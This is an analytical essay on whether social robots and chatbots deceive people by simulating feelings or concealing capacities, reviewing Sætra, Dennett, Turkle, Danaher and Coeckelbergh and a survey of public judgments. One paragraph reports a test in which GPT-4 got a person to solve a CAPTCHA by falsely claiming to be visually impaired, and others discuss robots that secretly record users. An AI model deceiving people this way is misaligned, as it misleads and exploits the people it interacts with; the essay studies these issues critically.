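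A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose someone tells 100 people about a misfortune, and half of them feel sympathy. If 80% of the sympathetic listeners and 20% of the others look sad, there are 40 sincere sad faces and 10 insincere ones, so a sad face indicates sympathy 80% of the time. Now suppose robots that always look sad and feel nothing replace 20 of the listeners, and half of the remaining 80 people are sympathetic. The sad faces then belong to 32 sympathetic people, 8 unsympathetic people and 20 robots. A sad face indicates sympathy only 53% of the time if the speaker can't tell which listeners are robots, but if she can, a sad human face still indicates sympathy 80% of the time.

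A copied signal therefore loses information mainly when the robot is disguised. For an obvious robot, Sætra's argument would need a psychological effect instead. People who react involuntarily to a robot's sad face, and find that it has no consequences, might come to react less strongly to sad faces in general, even if they never mistake a robot for a person. But people see actors cry on screen for years and still respond when a friend cries, so only experiments can show whether this effect occurs.

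He uses white lies as an everyday example of how a signal loses its value. He grants that they can be useful, as when a manager's overly positive feedback improves an employee's performance, but he thinks even these lies do some harm, since both sides usually recognize them. But the harm is a loss of credibility on one subject, as with the partner who praises every outfit. By the same reasoning, a robot's false sympathy should mainly make people distrust sympathy from robots.

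### Selection for distrust

The second mechanism also has an evolutionary part. Deception of this kind exploits social instincts, so people who respond less to social cues are harder to exploit. If robots make exploitation common, Sætra suggests, these people will do better, and over time humans could become less sociable and less trusting. This could happen even if nobody noticed the deception, because selection depends on how people fare. He concedes that evolution would be much slower than learning.

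The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, gives an idea of how slow:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is the difference between the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average in the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that is due to genes that parents pass on in this way, and *R* is the resulting change in the average in the next generation. In a 2008 study of twins, David Cesarini and colleagues put the heritability of how much people entrust to a stranger in a money game at roughly 10 to 20%. If heritability is 20%, and robots do so much harm that people one standard deviation more trusting than average have 5% fewer children, average trust falls by 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 standard deviations, per generation. A fall of half a standard deviation then takes 50 generations, or about 1,500 years. If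 those people have 1% fewer children, it takes about 7,500 years.

These figures favor the argument by assuming that people deceived by robots have fewer children. It is unclear why being oversold a subscription by a robot would have that effect. Even with that assumption, genetic selection is too slow to matter to any decision about robots.

Cultural selection can be much faster, because people copy those who seem to be doing well. Suppose 90% of people trust strangers, and each year everyone compares how well they are doing with one other person chosen at random. A truster who meets a distruster has a 10% chance of becoming a distruster, and distrusters never change. Trusters then fall to half the population in about 22 years.

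But distrust spreads this way only if it benefits the people who adopt it, or seems to. In the earlier example of the strangers, people who could recognise robots always did better than people who trusted nobody, so selection of either kind would favour the ability to tell robots from humans. A robot could not charm someone who responded to no social cues, but that person would also be worse at making friends and finding people to work with.

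Sætra's account of culture supports the same conclusion. He describes culture as a way to adapt faster than evolution allows, and says that social norms may help people cope with new entities such as robots. A norm of ignoring robots' smiles could spread as quickly as a general distrust of smiles, and people would lose less by adopting it.

### Whether people deceive themselves

A common objection is that users are at fault because they see minds everywhere. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, most people who watched a short film of moving triangles and a circle described it as a story about characters with motives. If people do this with triangles, the objection goes, robots are not especially deceptive. Researchers also disagree about whether such anthropomorphism is a mistake. Nyholm and colleagues report that some think it can lead to deception, while others think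 it can be useful or fitting.

Sætra replies that the deceptiveness of other devices does not excuse people who cause robots to deceive, whether on purpose or through neglect. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that Sætra co-wrote with Aroyo, de Bruyne and others, likewise holds that responsible designers must allow for the human tendency to anthropomorphise. This is a good answer about blame, because designers who know that people anthropomorphise robots can't fault them for doing so.

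This answer is weaker as a claim about effects. Children have grown up with dolls and talking cartoon animals for generations, and adults shout at their cars, but nobody has shown that any of this made people trust each other less. Sætra therefore needs a reason to expect robots to have a different effect.

*On Talkwithability* (Pezzica 2022) develops Sætra's argument with an account of when a robot's design is deceptive. Leon Pezzica uses the design theorist Donald Norman's concept of an affordance, a use that an object makes possible for a particular agent. An object can seem to offer a use that it doesn't, like the tunnel painted on a rock that the cartoon coyote runs into. People can talk *to* a toaster, but nothing about it suggests that they could talk *with* it. A robot with a face that reacts to speech does suggest this, and Pezzica counts its design as deceptive if it can't hold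 a humanlike conversation. He says the same would apply to chatbots if they gave the same impression.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work Pezzica was discussing, had argued that talk of deception presupposes an outside standpoint for judging whether a relationship with a robot is real. Pezzica answers that no such standpoint is needed, because a user discovers the gap herself when the conversation fails. In *Response*, Coeckelbergh (2022) says that he and his commentators disagree about deception and about whether real and perceived affordances differ at all.

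Pezzica's test explains why a robot misleads people more than a toaster does, but it supports the erosion argument less than he suggests. A user who finds out that her robot is a poor talker has learned something about robots, but Pezzica relies on Sætra for the further claim that people will trust each other less. The test is also dated. In 2022 he thought robots were far from holding humanlike conversations, and language models have since made fluent conversation ordinary. A fluent robot passes his test even if it is using the conversation to sell its owner something, and Sætra has most reason to worry about that kind of robot. The important difference between robots and dolls or cartoon triangles may be that a company can use a robot's responses, day after day, to get something from the user.

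### Dennett's counterfeit people

Disguise is much easier for software than for a robot with a body. Simon (2025), in *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, distinguishes four related forms of deception that result from generative AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known warning about disguised software in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted governments to outlaw making them or passing them along.

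In extracts reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett argues that those who control counterfeit people will be able to direct people's attention and exploit their fears to talk them into policies that make them still easier to manipulate. Others will stop paying attention and become passive. Either way, he says, citizens no longer give the informed consent that democracy depends on. He expects enormous damage to trust even if people learn reliable ways to expose the fakes. In Tufts Now's interview *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he ranked the loss of trust as a more pressing danger than lost jobs or changes in warfare, because people would no longer know which testimony or evidence to believe.

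Dennett told the interviewer about a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be visually impaired. He described the model as having evaded control, which overstates what happened, since outside evaluators had set up the task and helped with it. The case still illustrates his worry well, because a worker who learns of the trick may doubt the next customer who says she can't see the puzzle, even if she is telling the truth.

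Dennett is describing what Sætra calls full deception, to which the arithmetic of mixed encounters applies most directly. Sætra fears that selection will make people less trusting, whereas Dennett fears that it will act on the software, which copies itself accurately and mutates fast. He compares the result to rats and pigeons, which live off humans without being under their control. Software can go through many generations in the time it takes to raise one child, so the slowness of selection on people is not a problem for his version.

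But Dennett's argument is no better tested than Sætra's. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist. The premise about democracy is also questionable, since many democracies have lasted even though voters have often been badly informed. Dennett said he would be grateful to anyone who could show he was wrong.

Some readers at Daily Nous thought Dennett's own philosophy undermined his argument. He had long held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict its behaviour, so they asked how he could call a convincing AI a fake. Another commenter answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Two systems might be about equally predictable in this way even though only one is conscious. The answer is sound, but the worry about trust doesn't depend on it, because someone who thinks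 she is talking to a neighbour when she is talking to a company's software has been misled even if the software has beliefs.

### False friends and false coins

The comparison with counterfeiting is older than Dennett's essay. *False friends and false coinage* (Elder, 2016) takes it from Aristotle and applies it to sociable robots. Aristotle thought that someone deceived by a pretended friend has more right to complain than someone deceived by a forger, because friendship is worth more than money.

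In a blog post, Alexis Elder (2016) asks readers to choose between two lives that would feel the same from the inside. In one, their closest friends are what they seem, and in the other, those friends are actors who never exploit them but don't care about them either. Elder expects most people to choose the real friends, and concludes that a robot may relieve a patient's feeling of loneliness while leaving him just as isolated. One reader objected that for many people in care homes the alternative is no company. Elder accepted that deception might sometimes be the best option, but said she was describing a moral drawback that carers should recognise even then. *Robot Friends for Autistic Children*, a chapter in which Elder extends the comparison to therapy robots, is fairly hopeful. She argues that the friendliness that makes these robots useful may lead children to prefer them to people,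 but that careful design and responsible use can reduce the risk.

Elder and Dennett draw different lessons from forgery. Elder is concerned with the person who accepts a counterfeit coin and so has something worth less than he thinks, even if he never finds out. Dennett's lesson is the relevant one for the erosion argument because it concerns everyone else who uses the currency.

The analogy between deception and forgery is partly right. People accept banknotes because nearly all of them are genuine. A forger profits from this acceptance and gives people a reason to withdraw it, and shopkeepers then check or refuse honest customers' notes. But a system of trust can survive a good deal of forgery. In the mid-2010s the Royal Mint estimated that about one in thirty British pound coins was fake. People kept accepting pound coins, presumably because a fake cost them so little, until a new coin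 replaced the old one in 2017.

In other ways forged money is a poor analogy for deceptive robots. Anyone who notices a forged note is tempted to pass it on, so forgeries reach people who never dealt with the forger, but a robot's owner can't pass on the affection it showed her. Enough forged money also raises prices and lowers the value of every genuine note, even if nobody detects it, whereas an undetected false friendship doesn't make other people's friendships less valuable. Finally, twenty-pound notes are meant to look alike, so a run of forgeries casts doubt on all of them. People know their friends and relatives individually, so doubts about counterfeit people would fall mostly on strangers, especially online.

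The analogy with counterfeit money is weakest for robots that nobody mistakes for people. Elder points out that there is nothing wrong with Monopoly money in itself, though it would be wrong to use it to convince confused patients that they were being paid. Monopoly money is in millions of homes, and it does not lead people to doubt real banknotes.

In one respect, though, trust is more fragile than money. A mint that finds too many forgeries of a coin can replace it with one that is harder to copy, but people can't replace a smile or a sympathetic tone of voice in this way.

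## Whether simulated feelings and concealed capacities wrong the user

The comparison with forged coins assumes that a robot's sad face is deceptive, which several philosophers deny. If they are right, most social robots don't deceive anyone by showing feelings, and the erosion argument must rely on robots that hide something, such as the one with the second camera.

### Turkle's charge

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of simulated feeling. In 2010 she wrote that simulated thinking might be thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Danaher quotes this line and sets out to answer it. Turkle had used almost the same words in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007) to describe how people felt in the early days of artificial intelligence,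 when they would accept that machines could think but not that they could feel. She believed that people were giving up this distinction.

Her evidence comes mostly from watching people with robots. In 2001, she and her colleagues introduced thirty children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, and then tried to demystify it. Cog's main developer explained how it tracked eyes and copied movements, and showed the children its program, a long list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes they were competing for its attention again. In a nursing home, a 72-year-old woman called Ruth, whose son had broken off contact with her, comforted herself by comforting the robot seal Paro. She stroked it and told it that it was sad and that life was hard.

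Turkle doesn't dispute that Ruth felt better, but she objects that the comfort depended on the fiction that Paro understood Ruth's trouble and cared about it. In her view, a relationship depends on what both parties feel, and Paro feels nothing. She also describes a former colleague, Richard, whom a car accident had left severely disabled. One of his carers had dragged him by his tubes, which he said a robot would never do. He still preferred that carer to a robot, because the carer "had a story" and he could find out about it. Many people in his position would choose the robot, but Turkle thinks they would be giving up a carer whose story they could learn.

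Turkle has since extended the charge to software. According to Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay on Turkle's book of the same name, she holds that a program deceives whenever it says "I". Taken literally, this would mean that a ticket machine deceives when it displays "I am out of change". Her more careful claim is that robots and chatbots feel nothing, and that people who settle for their company give up more than they gain, even when it comforts them. Danaher replies mainly to the first part.

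### Behaviour as evidence

Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that outward behaviour is sufficient evidence for deciding how to treat a robot. On this view, if a robot consistently acts as though it cares for its owner, she is entitled to respond as if it does. Danaher's claim is only about how anyone can know of feelings. He leaves open what feelings are, whereas some philosophers once held that they are nothing more than behaviour.

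He argues for it in two steps. First, people have direct access only to their own feelings. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has to go by what he says and does. Second, no other evidence outweighs behaviour. A whimpering dog is a living thing and a whimpering robot isn't, but Danaher sees no reason why the material should matter if the robot behaves consistently as a suffering creature would. He doesn't think the dog's brain settles the question either. He notes that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and yet behave much like everyone else, and argues that nobody who saw their scans would start doubting their feelings. He thinks the same would hold for an imaginary person who behaved normally and turned out to have no brain tissue at all.

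A single gesture is not enough, though. Danaher sets two tests:

- **Completeness.** The observer should look at a wide range of behaviour. A pair of painted eyes doesn't show that a robot can see. It would be better evidence if the robot followed someone around the room with its gaze and could describe her clothes.
- **Consistency.** The robot's behaviour should not conflict with the signal. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against its owner's interests on others may be a false friend.

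A robot that fails the second test may be deceptive. If a robot fails only the first, because it shows some affection but does little else that friends do, he considers its affection unsophisticated, not false. He concludes that a signal of feeling is not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

The second step of the argument is weaker because it leaves out evidence about how the behaviour came about. Behaviour is evidence of a feeling only if it would be less likely without the feeling. In the earlier example, sympathetic listeners were four times as likely as the others to look sad, so a sad face was good evidence of sympathy. But a hospital robot programmed to look sad whenever it gives bad news will do so whether or not it feels anything, so its sad face gives the patient no evidence of feeling. The same would be true of an actor following a script, so the objection doesn't depend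 on what the robot is made of.

Danaher could answer that no programmer can script everything, so a robot that passed a demanding test of completeness would supply real evidence. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2020, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about love and grief, and the models can talk about feelings at length because people have done so. Behaviour that would be a sign of feeling in an animal is weaker evidence in a system that has learned to imitate the signs, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. Turkle makes a related complaint in an essay for MIT Technology Review, where she says that machines now pass a kind of Turing test for empathy, but that such a test measures behaviour when it should measure authenticity. On its own, her complaint only contradicts Danaher, since she doesn't say how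 anyone could measure authenticity, but the gaming problem gives her a reason to distrust the behaviour.

Danaher also argues from caution that people who are unsure which beings they have duties to should include too many rather than too few. This is a sensible rule for treating a robot that might be in pain, since a mistake would only mean some unnecessary kindness. But it doesn't apply to whether a robot cares about its owner. If she wrongly believes that it does, she may spend years on an indifferent companion and let human friendships lapse. Caution therefore gives her a reason to doubt that the robot is her friend, and she can consistently doubt this and still refuse to kick it.

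Finally, present robots do worse on Danaher's tests than his conclusion suggests. A hospital robot whose face droops on cue but which does nothing else a sorry person would do is much closer to painted eyes than to a grieving friend. Danaher would call its sympathy incomplete. But a patient who takes the face for sympathy still has the wrong impression, and Danaher admits that someone could exploit people's tendency to jump to such conclusions. If ethical behaviourism is true, it clears a robot that consistently performs a wide range of caring acts of deceiving its users, but it offers a much weaker defence of a robot seal.

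### Emotion without false beliefs

Danaher and Turkle disagree about whether a robot's emotional signals are true, but both assume that they can be true or false. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, reject that assumption. They trace it to Descartes's view that the body produces emotions inside a person, who may then show, hide or fake them. On their account, emotional expression is a way for two agents to adjust to each other. One person smiles and the other relaxes, without either needing a theory of the other's mind. Engineers can build such an exchange into a robot, so that its expression prompts a feeling in the user, whose response prompts a further expression. On this view, the robot's smile can't be a false report of happiness because it doesn't report an inner state.

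They give the example of a friend who lends someone a jigsaw and warns that it is "a bit temperamental". The friend means that the borrower should go gently and find out for himself when care is needed; he doesn't believe that the saw has moods. Airenti (2018) similarly argues in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* that people treat a thing as human when it occupies a human partner's place in an interaction, whatever they believe about its nature. This would explain why Cog's young visitors went back to playing with it so soon after seeing the code.

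The jigsaw shows that people can talk and react in this way without a false belief, but not that robots have no effect on what people believe. Damiano and Dumouchel concede that such reactions often lead to beliefs about a thing's mental states. The framework paper *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* cites studies in which people credited robots with more thought and emotion the more human the robots looked. Turkle and her colleagues sent thirty schoolchildren home with Furbies, furry toys that begin by speaking an invented language and gradually switch to English. Most of the children were convinced that they had taught their Furby English. The toy's behaviour led them to believe this, though they didn't need to believe it to enjoy the toy.

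If a robot's smile acts directly on its owner's feelings, as it does on their account, a company can use it to sell him things without giving him any false belief. He could then complain of manipulation, but not of deception. Damiano and Dumouchel still object to condemning all emotional robots as fakes, because this puts a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills in the same class as a sex robot with a setting for rape. Calling the sex robot fake even sounds like an excuse for it. They don't claim, though, that every use of emotional robots is harmless.

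### The comparison with stage magic

A magician's audience enjoys an illusion, usually without being wronged by it. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) asks whether the same could be true of people who use robots. He starts from a 1993 paper by Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple. Tognazzini pointed out that a magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre. Designers could likewise give a computer a warm and intelligent character, as long as people knew it was a character. Coeckelbergh finds this ethics of honesty attractive, but notes that robots on the market often fall short of it because their makers hide the tricks.

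Tognazzini treats what the designer sees as reality and what the user sees as illusion, whereas Coeckelbergh says that designer, user and machine give a performance together. A woman who chats with a companion robot is part of the performance, since there would be no conversation without her. He would ask whether the performance is good for the people who take part, rather than whether it is real. By that standard, people might welcome a robot that mows the lawn and accept one that plays the friend to an adult, but reject one that plays the friend to a young child. Responsibility for the outcome falls on designers and users, and not on the machine, because it can react to a complaint but cannot answer for what it did.

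Coeckelbergh's earlier paper, *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, splits the charge of deception into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. The first fails because robots have no intentions, and their designers usually mean to make communication easier. He thinks the other two rely on ideas about authenticity that people may one day give up, though not soon, and he proposes asking whether an emotional response suits its setting. In the meantime, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking the charge.

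Dropping the word "deception" changes less than Coeckelbergh hopes. He says that a performance of emotion is a problem if somebody claimed that the machine really had emotions, and applying that standard requires asking whether the claim was true. The same question comes up in judging whether a robot's friendship is good for a lonely widow, since it matters a good deal whether she thinks the robot would miss her.

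Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison with a magic show for people who know a fair amount about robotics, who can enjoy the show while trying to work out how it is done. They think it fits badly when the audience is naive, very young or cognitively impaired. Duration also matters, because a magic show ends after an hour or two, while a companion robot may be in the room every day for years.

Coeckelbergh partly answers these objections by asking who has the power to deceive whom. He accepts trickery only if that power is widely shared and the result meets other ethical standards. A company that writes the software for every robot it sells has far more of this power than any owner, so his position gives him grounds to criticise such a company.

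### Children and people with dementia

The Sharkeys judge a deception by its effects and do not condemn every illusion. They worry most about babies. They argue that a robot that minded a baby for long periods might prevent the baby from forming a secure attachment to its parents. They admit that this is speculation, since nobody could ethically run the experiment, but they cite indirect evidence. Children in Romanian orphanages who had little human contact developed attachment disorders, and infant monkeys in Harry Harlow's experiments did very badly with only wire or cloth "mothers" for company.

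This evidence is about neglect. The orphans were not deceived, and a baby left all day with a machine that looked nothing like a person would presumably suffer at least as much as one left with a smiling robot. Deception matters here because a convincing robot may mislead a parent into thinking it can look after a child, who may then be harmed. For example, the Sharkeys suggest that a robot might be unable to tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster.

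An older child whose robot companion always agrees and puts up with selfishness may get less practice in the give and take of friendship. A child may also confide in a robot without knowing that a company can read or use what the child says. The Sharkeys cite a 2007 study by Fumihide Tanaka and colleagues in which toddlers at a day-care centre formed a bond with a social robot over five months. The study supports the premise that children grow attached to robots, but the Sharkeys say there is little clear evidence on whether the attachment harms them.

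The Sharkeys worry that attachment to a robot may crowd out human company for people with dementia, and that relatives may visit less because they think the robot is meeting the need. Turkle found that many families felt easier about leaving an elderly parent with Paro than in front of a wall or a television. She doesn't report that they visited less often, and relatives who feel less guilty about leaving might visit more. The worry is reasonable, but confirming it would require counting visits before and after the robot arrives.

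These harms would wrong the user even if Danaher were right about feelings. For example, a robot whose affection passed both his tests could still take up time that a child would otherwise have spent learning to share.

### Whether the two kinds are really one

Danaher excuses simulated feeling but condemns concealed capacity, so his argument depends on the two being separate. Sætra objects that a robot that signals something it lacks always hides something too, as when it strokes its chin as if thinking and thereby conceals how fast it can answer.

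Danaher's examples of the averted head and the dummy eyes are weaker evidence against Sætra's view than they first seem. The averted head conceals the filming, but it also falsely signals that the robot has stopped watching. The dummy eyes signal sight, which conceals the robot's blindness. If an absence counts as a state, each example belongs to both kinds of deception, as Sætra says.

Danaher could better defend the distinction by comparing it with medical tests. A test that wrongly reports a disease also conceals the patient's good health, yet doctors distinguish false positives from false negatives because the first lead to unnecessary treatment and the second to missed treatment. Likewise, a robot's user can rely on feelings the robot only simulates or fail to guard against capacities it conceals. Distinguishing these deceptions by the mistakes they cause should suit Sætra, who wants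 to classify deception by its effect on the person deceived.

But it doesn't support Danaher's ranking of the two. Andy, a 74-year-old whom Turkle and her colleagues met in a nursing home, kept a robot doll in his room. He said that seeing its face when he woke made him feel that "somebody is watching over me". If a frail man living alone took that feeling literally, he might not bother with an alarm, and could lie for hours after a fall. The robot would not be secretly recording him, but he would be worse off than many people whose devices do record them. Danaher could reply that the robot's eyes fail his tests, since it does nothing else that a watcher would do. That is true, and it means that we have to judge each case by those tests rather than by the category of the signal.

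### Robot betrayal

Writers on concealed capacities first worried about privacy. People adjust their behavior to who seems to be watching, so Kaminski and colleagues' robot, which averts its eyes while it records, misleads them. Leong and Selinger took up the example and built a taxonomy of the ways humanlike features mislead. As Danaher reports, they cite psychological studies in which such features automatically trigger the expectations people have of other humans. These expectations do not protect people against a robot with abilities no human has, such as seeing in infrared. Leong and Selinger want robots to show clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

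Phones and websites also collect data without their users' knowledge, so Danaher asks what makes it worse when a robot does so. Isaac and Bridewell propose a general rule that permits deception if it serves a greater good. A company gathering marketing data could hardly appeal to that rule, but a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack perhaps could. Danaher thinks social robots need a stricter standard, which he finds in *On Betrayal* (2017) by the philosopher Avishai Margalit.

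Margalit distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A sale is a typical thin relation, with a limited purpose and parties who owe each other little beyond the contract and ordinary decency. Family and friendship are thick relations, in which the parties owe each other loyalty. A sense of belonging, shared memories and a shared meaning form what Margalit calls the glue of a thick relation. Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving someone good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. It typically involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

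Danaher argues that some robots belong in thick relations. Manufacturers market them as companions and carers, and shouldn't escape the duties of those roles by pointing out that the product is a machine. Robots may also build up the glue of a thick relation by sharing moments with their owners and helping them over the years. A robot that serves coffee in a shop would stay in a thin relation with its customers. But if a companion robot secretly records its owner for a company, the owner, the robot and the company stand in the same triangle as the wife, the husband and the lover. The betrayal doesn't depend on the owner finding out, because the recording gives her good reason to reconsider the relation whether or not she knows about it.

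Margalit himself suggests at one point that only humans have thick relations. Danaher answers with ethical behaviourism. If behaviour is enough for genuine affection, he argues, a robot can be a genuine party to a friendship. He adds that, ironically, people who regard all robot affection as fake cannot easily explain why a companion robot that spies is worse than a phone that spies.

They can explain it easily. Suppose a fraudster courts a lonely man online for a year and then empties his bank account. The affection was fake from the first message, and this makes the wrong worse than ordinary theft, because the fraudster used the man's trust and hopes to get at the money. Turkle could say the same of a company that sells an affectionate robot and spies through it. Danaher's point about marketing requires only that a firm that invites customers to treat its product as a friend takes on some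 of a friend's obligations, whatever the product feels. So one can accept most of what Danaher says about betrayal and still reject his view of simulated feeling.

Danaher's Cyrano question, about whose motives a robot's signals serve, matters most when deciding who betrayed the user. In the play, Roxane falls in love with a man who is partly Cyrano and partly the handsome Christian, and the Cyrano behind a robot may be benign or malicious. An owner can't tell which by watching her robot's face. She would have to know where the recordings go and how the manufacturer makes its money. Danaher's test of consistency can take account of such facts once somebody uncovers them, usually a journalist or a regulator rather than the owner.

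Danaher expects a loyal robot to deceive outsiders on its owner's behalf at times, as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. He also accepts that a robot with several users may face conflicting loyalties, for instance if a teenager confides in it and a parent then asks what was said. A robot that lies to visitors out of loyalty could damage the culture of trust more than one that feigns affection for its owner, because the visitors are the strangers whose trust is at stake.

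### Loyalty as a legal duty

The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to act in the interest of their clients or beneficiaries, whether or not they are friends. Danaher suggests that robots, or the companies that make and control them, might have such duties to users. These duties would determine whose interests a robot's signals may serve. Users could also rely on them without settling whether the robot has feelings, just as a client can rely on her lawyer without believing that the lawyer is fond of her.

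Danaher's first reservation is that fiduciary law covers a narrow range of professional relationships, so lawmakers would have to extend it a long way to cover a household robot companion. He also thinks that relying on it alone would overlook the benefits of welcoming robots as friends, though this will persuade only people who share his view of robot friendship.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies holding personal data should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company that depends on targeted advertising also has duties to its shareholders, which conflict with its duties to users. A manufacturer that sold robots cheaply and made its profit from their recordings would face the same conflict, whereas one that made its money from the sale price would find it much easier to be loyal to users.

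### What remains of the erosion argument

If Danaher is right about feelings, Sætra's argument doesn't apply to the robots people meet most often. An owner whose robot is completely and consistently affectionate has nothing to discover later, so she has no betrayal to learn from. Damiano and Dumouchel's view has the same implication, because someone who never held a false belief can't find out that it was false. And if Coeckelbergh's users know they are taking part in a performance, they should become no more suspicious of their neighbours than a magician's audience does. Sætra's argument would apply only to concealed capacities such as hidden cameras, which are rarer and damage trust only when somebody exposes them. Exposure might then do more harm than usual, because people take betrayal by a companion harder than a breach of contract.

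Turkle fears a different kind of loss from Sætra, so her charge, if right, does not simply restore Sætra's argument. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports her concern that people lose empathy by using robots they can switch off whenever they become inconvenient. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she warns that chatbot companions could weaken people's emotional capacities and even democratic values. In her account, people get out of practice with one another because they have found undemanding company, rather than losing trust because a machine has cheated them. This could weaken cooperation even if every robot were labelled as feeling nothing, so honest design would not solve the problem. Her evidence, largely interviews and observation, shows that some people prefer machines but not that they have become worse at dealing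 with people.

Sætra's remaining argument doesn't depend on whether simulated feeling is deceptive. He holds that a signal loses its value for humans when robots exploit it, which can happen even if nobody lies. In the earlier example with disguised robots, 32 of the 60 sad faces belonged to sympathetic people and 20 to robots. Someone in trouble mostly wants to know who will help. If only the sympathetic people help, a sad face predicts help just 53% of the time. But suppose 16 of the 20 robots also help. Help then follows 48 of the 60 sad faces, or 80%, the same rate as among people alone.

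Danaher's test of completeness therefore matters even to someone who rejects his view of feelings, because it checks whether the rest of the behaviour matches the signal. A disguised robot that looks sad but does not otherwise act sad makes sad faces less informative for everyone, even if Danaher would call its sadness only incomplete.

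## How people judge deceptive robots

Danaher mostly excuses robots that simulate feelings but condemns those that conceal their capacities, while Turkle objects to simulated feelings too. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people recruited online about Danaher's three kinds of deception. Few researchers had asked ordinary people before.

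Each person read one of three short stories:

- **A lie about the world.** Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and hearing this may bring back painful memories. The robot says he will be home soon.
- **A hidden capacity.** Alex rents a holiday house in an area that has had a string of robberies. A robot housekeeper, which seems to do nothing but clean, is also recording video while Alex is there.
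- **A simulated feeling.** A robot works in a home goods store as part of a research project. While helping a colleague, Anita, to carry a couch, it says it will feel really sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and gets another worker to help her.

Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to 100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether the behaviour was deceptive at all, how they would justify it, and whether anyone else in the story had deceived. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings were spread. (The published group sizes add up to 496.)

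| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Complaint of soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Mean approval | 22.7 (59.4) | −74.6 (47.2) | −39.3 (56.8) |
| Mean deceptiveness | 62.4 (31.6) | 78.3 (26.6) | 60.4 (33.3) |
| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Gave a common justification | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said it was unjustifiable | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Named another deceiver | 22% | 80% | 26% |

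People thought the filming was the most deceptive behaviour and disapproved of it most. They found the lie and the complaint about equally deceptive, yet mean approval of the two differed by 62 points, so approval evidently depends on more than how deceptive people think a robot is. The approval ratings also varied so widely that each story must have had both supporters and opponents.

Most of those who justified the lie said that it prevented harm (64 people) or spared Maria's feelings (34). To justify the filming, 23 people mentioned robberies or safety, and 15 suggested that the video was for checking the robot's cleaning. Of the 45 common justifications for the complaint, 44 were that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. These numbers probably overstate how many people accepted the excuses, because everyone was asked how they *would* justify the behaviour.

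In the filming story, 111 of the 161 readers said that the owner or manager of the house was also deceiving Alex, and 16 named the programmer or maker. In the other two stories, most people named only the robot. These readers generally named a human deceiver only when somebody had an obvious motive, whereas Sætra holds that the deceiver is always human. Even among those who pointed out that the store robot was merely programmed, 62% named no other deceiver. A company that misleads people through a friendly robot may therefore escape some blame. Rosero and colleagues cite experiments by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying. The students blamed a pre-programmed AI agent less than an avatar they believed a person was controlling.

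### How the answers compare with the philosophers' views

The results support Danaher's view that concealment is the worst kind of deception. They give less support to his doubt that most simulated feeling is deceptive, since 55% of readers called the robot's complaint of soreness deceptive, the same share that called an outright lie deceptive.

However, the story doesn't test Danaher's ethical behaviourism, because readers learn from the text that the robot cannot have feelings instead of having to judge by its behaviour. He could also say that a robot which complains of soreness but shows no other sign of it fails his test of completeness.

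Because philosophers argue about simulated feeling, Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure about it than about the other two kinds of deception. Instead, about a fifth of readers were unsure in each story, and the team suggests that the issue may divide ordinary people less than it divides researchers. But people can be sure of their own answers and still disagree with each other. Of those who took a side on the complaint, 92 called it deceptive and 36 did not. That is a substantial disagreement, though no greater than the one over the lie.

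It is also odd that 38 people said it was not deceptive to tell a widow that her dead husband would be home soon. Some may call a lie "deceptive" only when they disapprove of it, and so not apply the word to a kind one. Others may think that a machine can't deceive. Either way, they were not applying Danaher's three conditions, so their answers can't show which philosopher has the better definition.

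### The trouble with one story per kind

The three stories differ in who is helped or harmed, as well as in the kind of deception. The lie is meant to protect the person who hears it, the filming exposes a guest for somebody else's benefit, and the complaint leaves another worker to carry a couch. People might have ranked the stories in the same order even if all three robots had told ordinary lies for these purposes.

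Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend writing stories that need only small changes to represent any of the three kinds of deception. For example, to keep Maria calm, her robot could lie about her husband, pretend to miss him too, or secretly measure her pulse while she talks about him. If people still disapproved most of the hidden measurement, that would be good evidence that they object to concealment itself.

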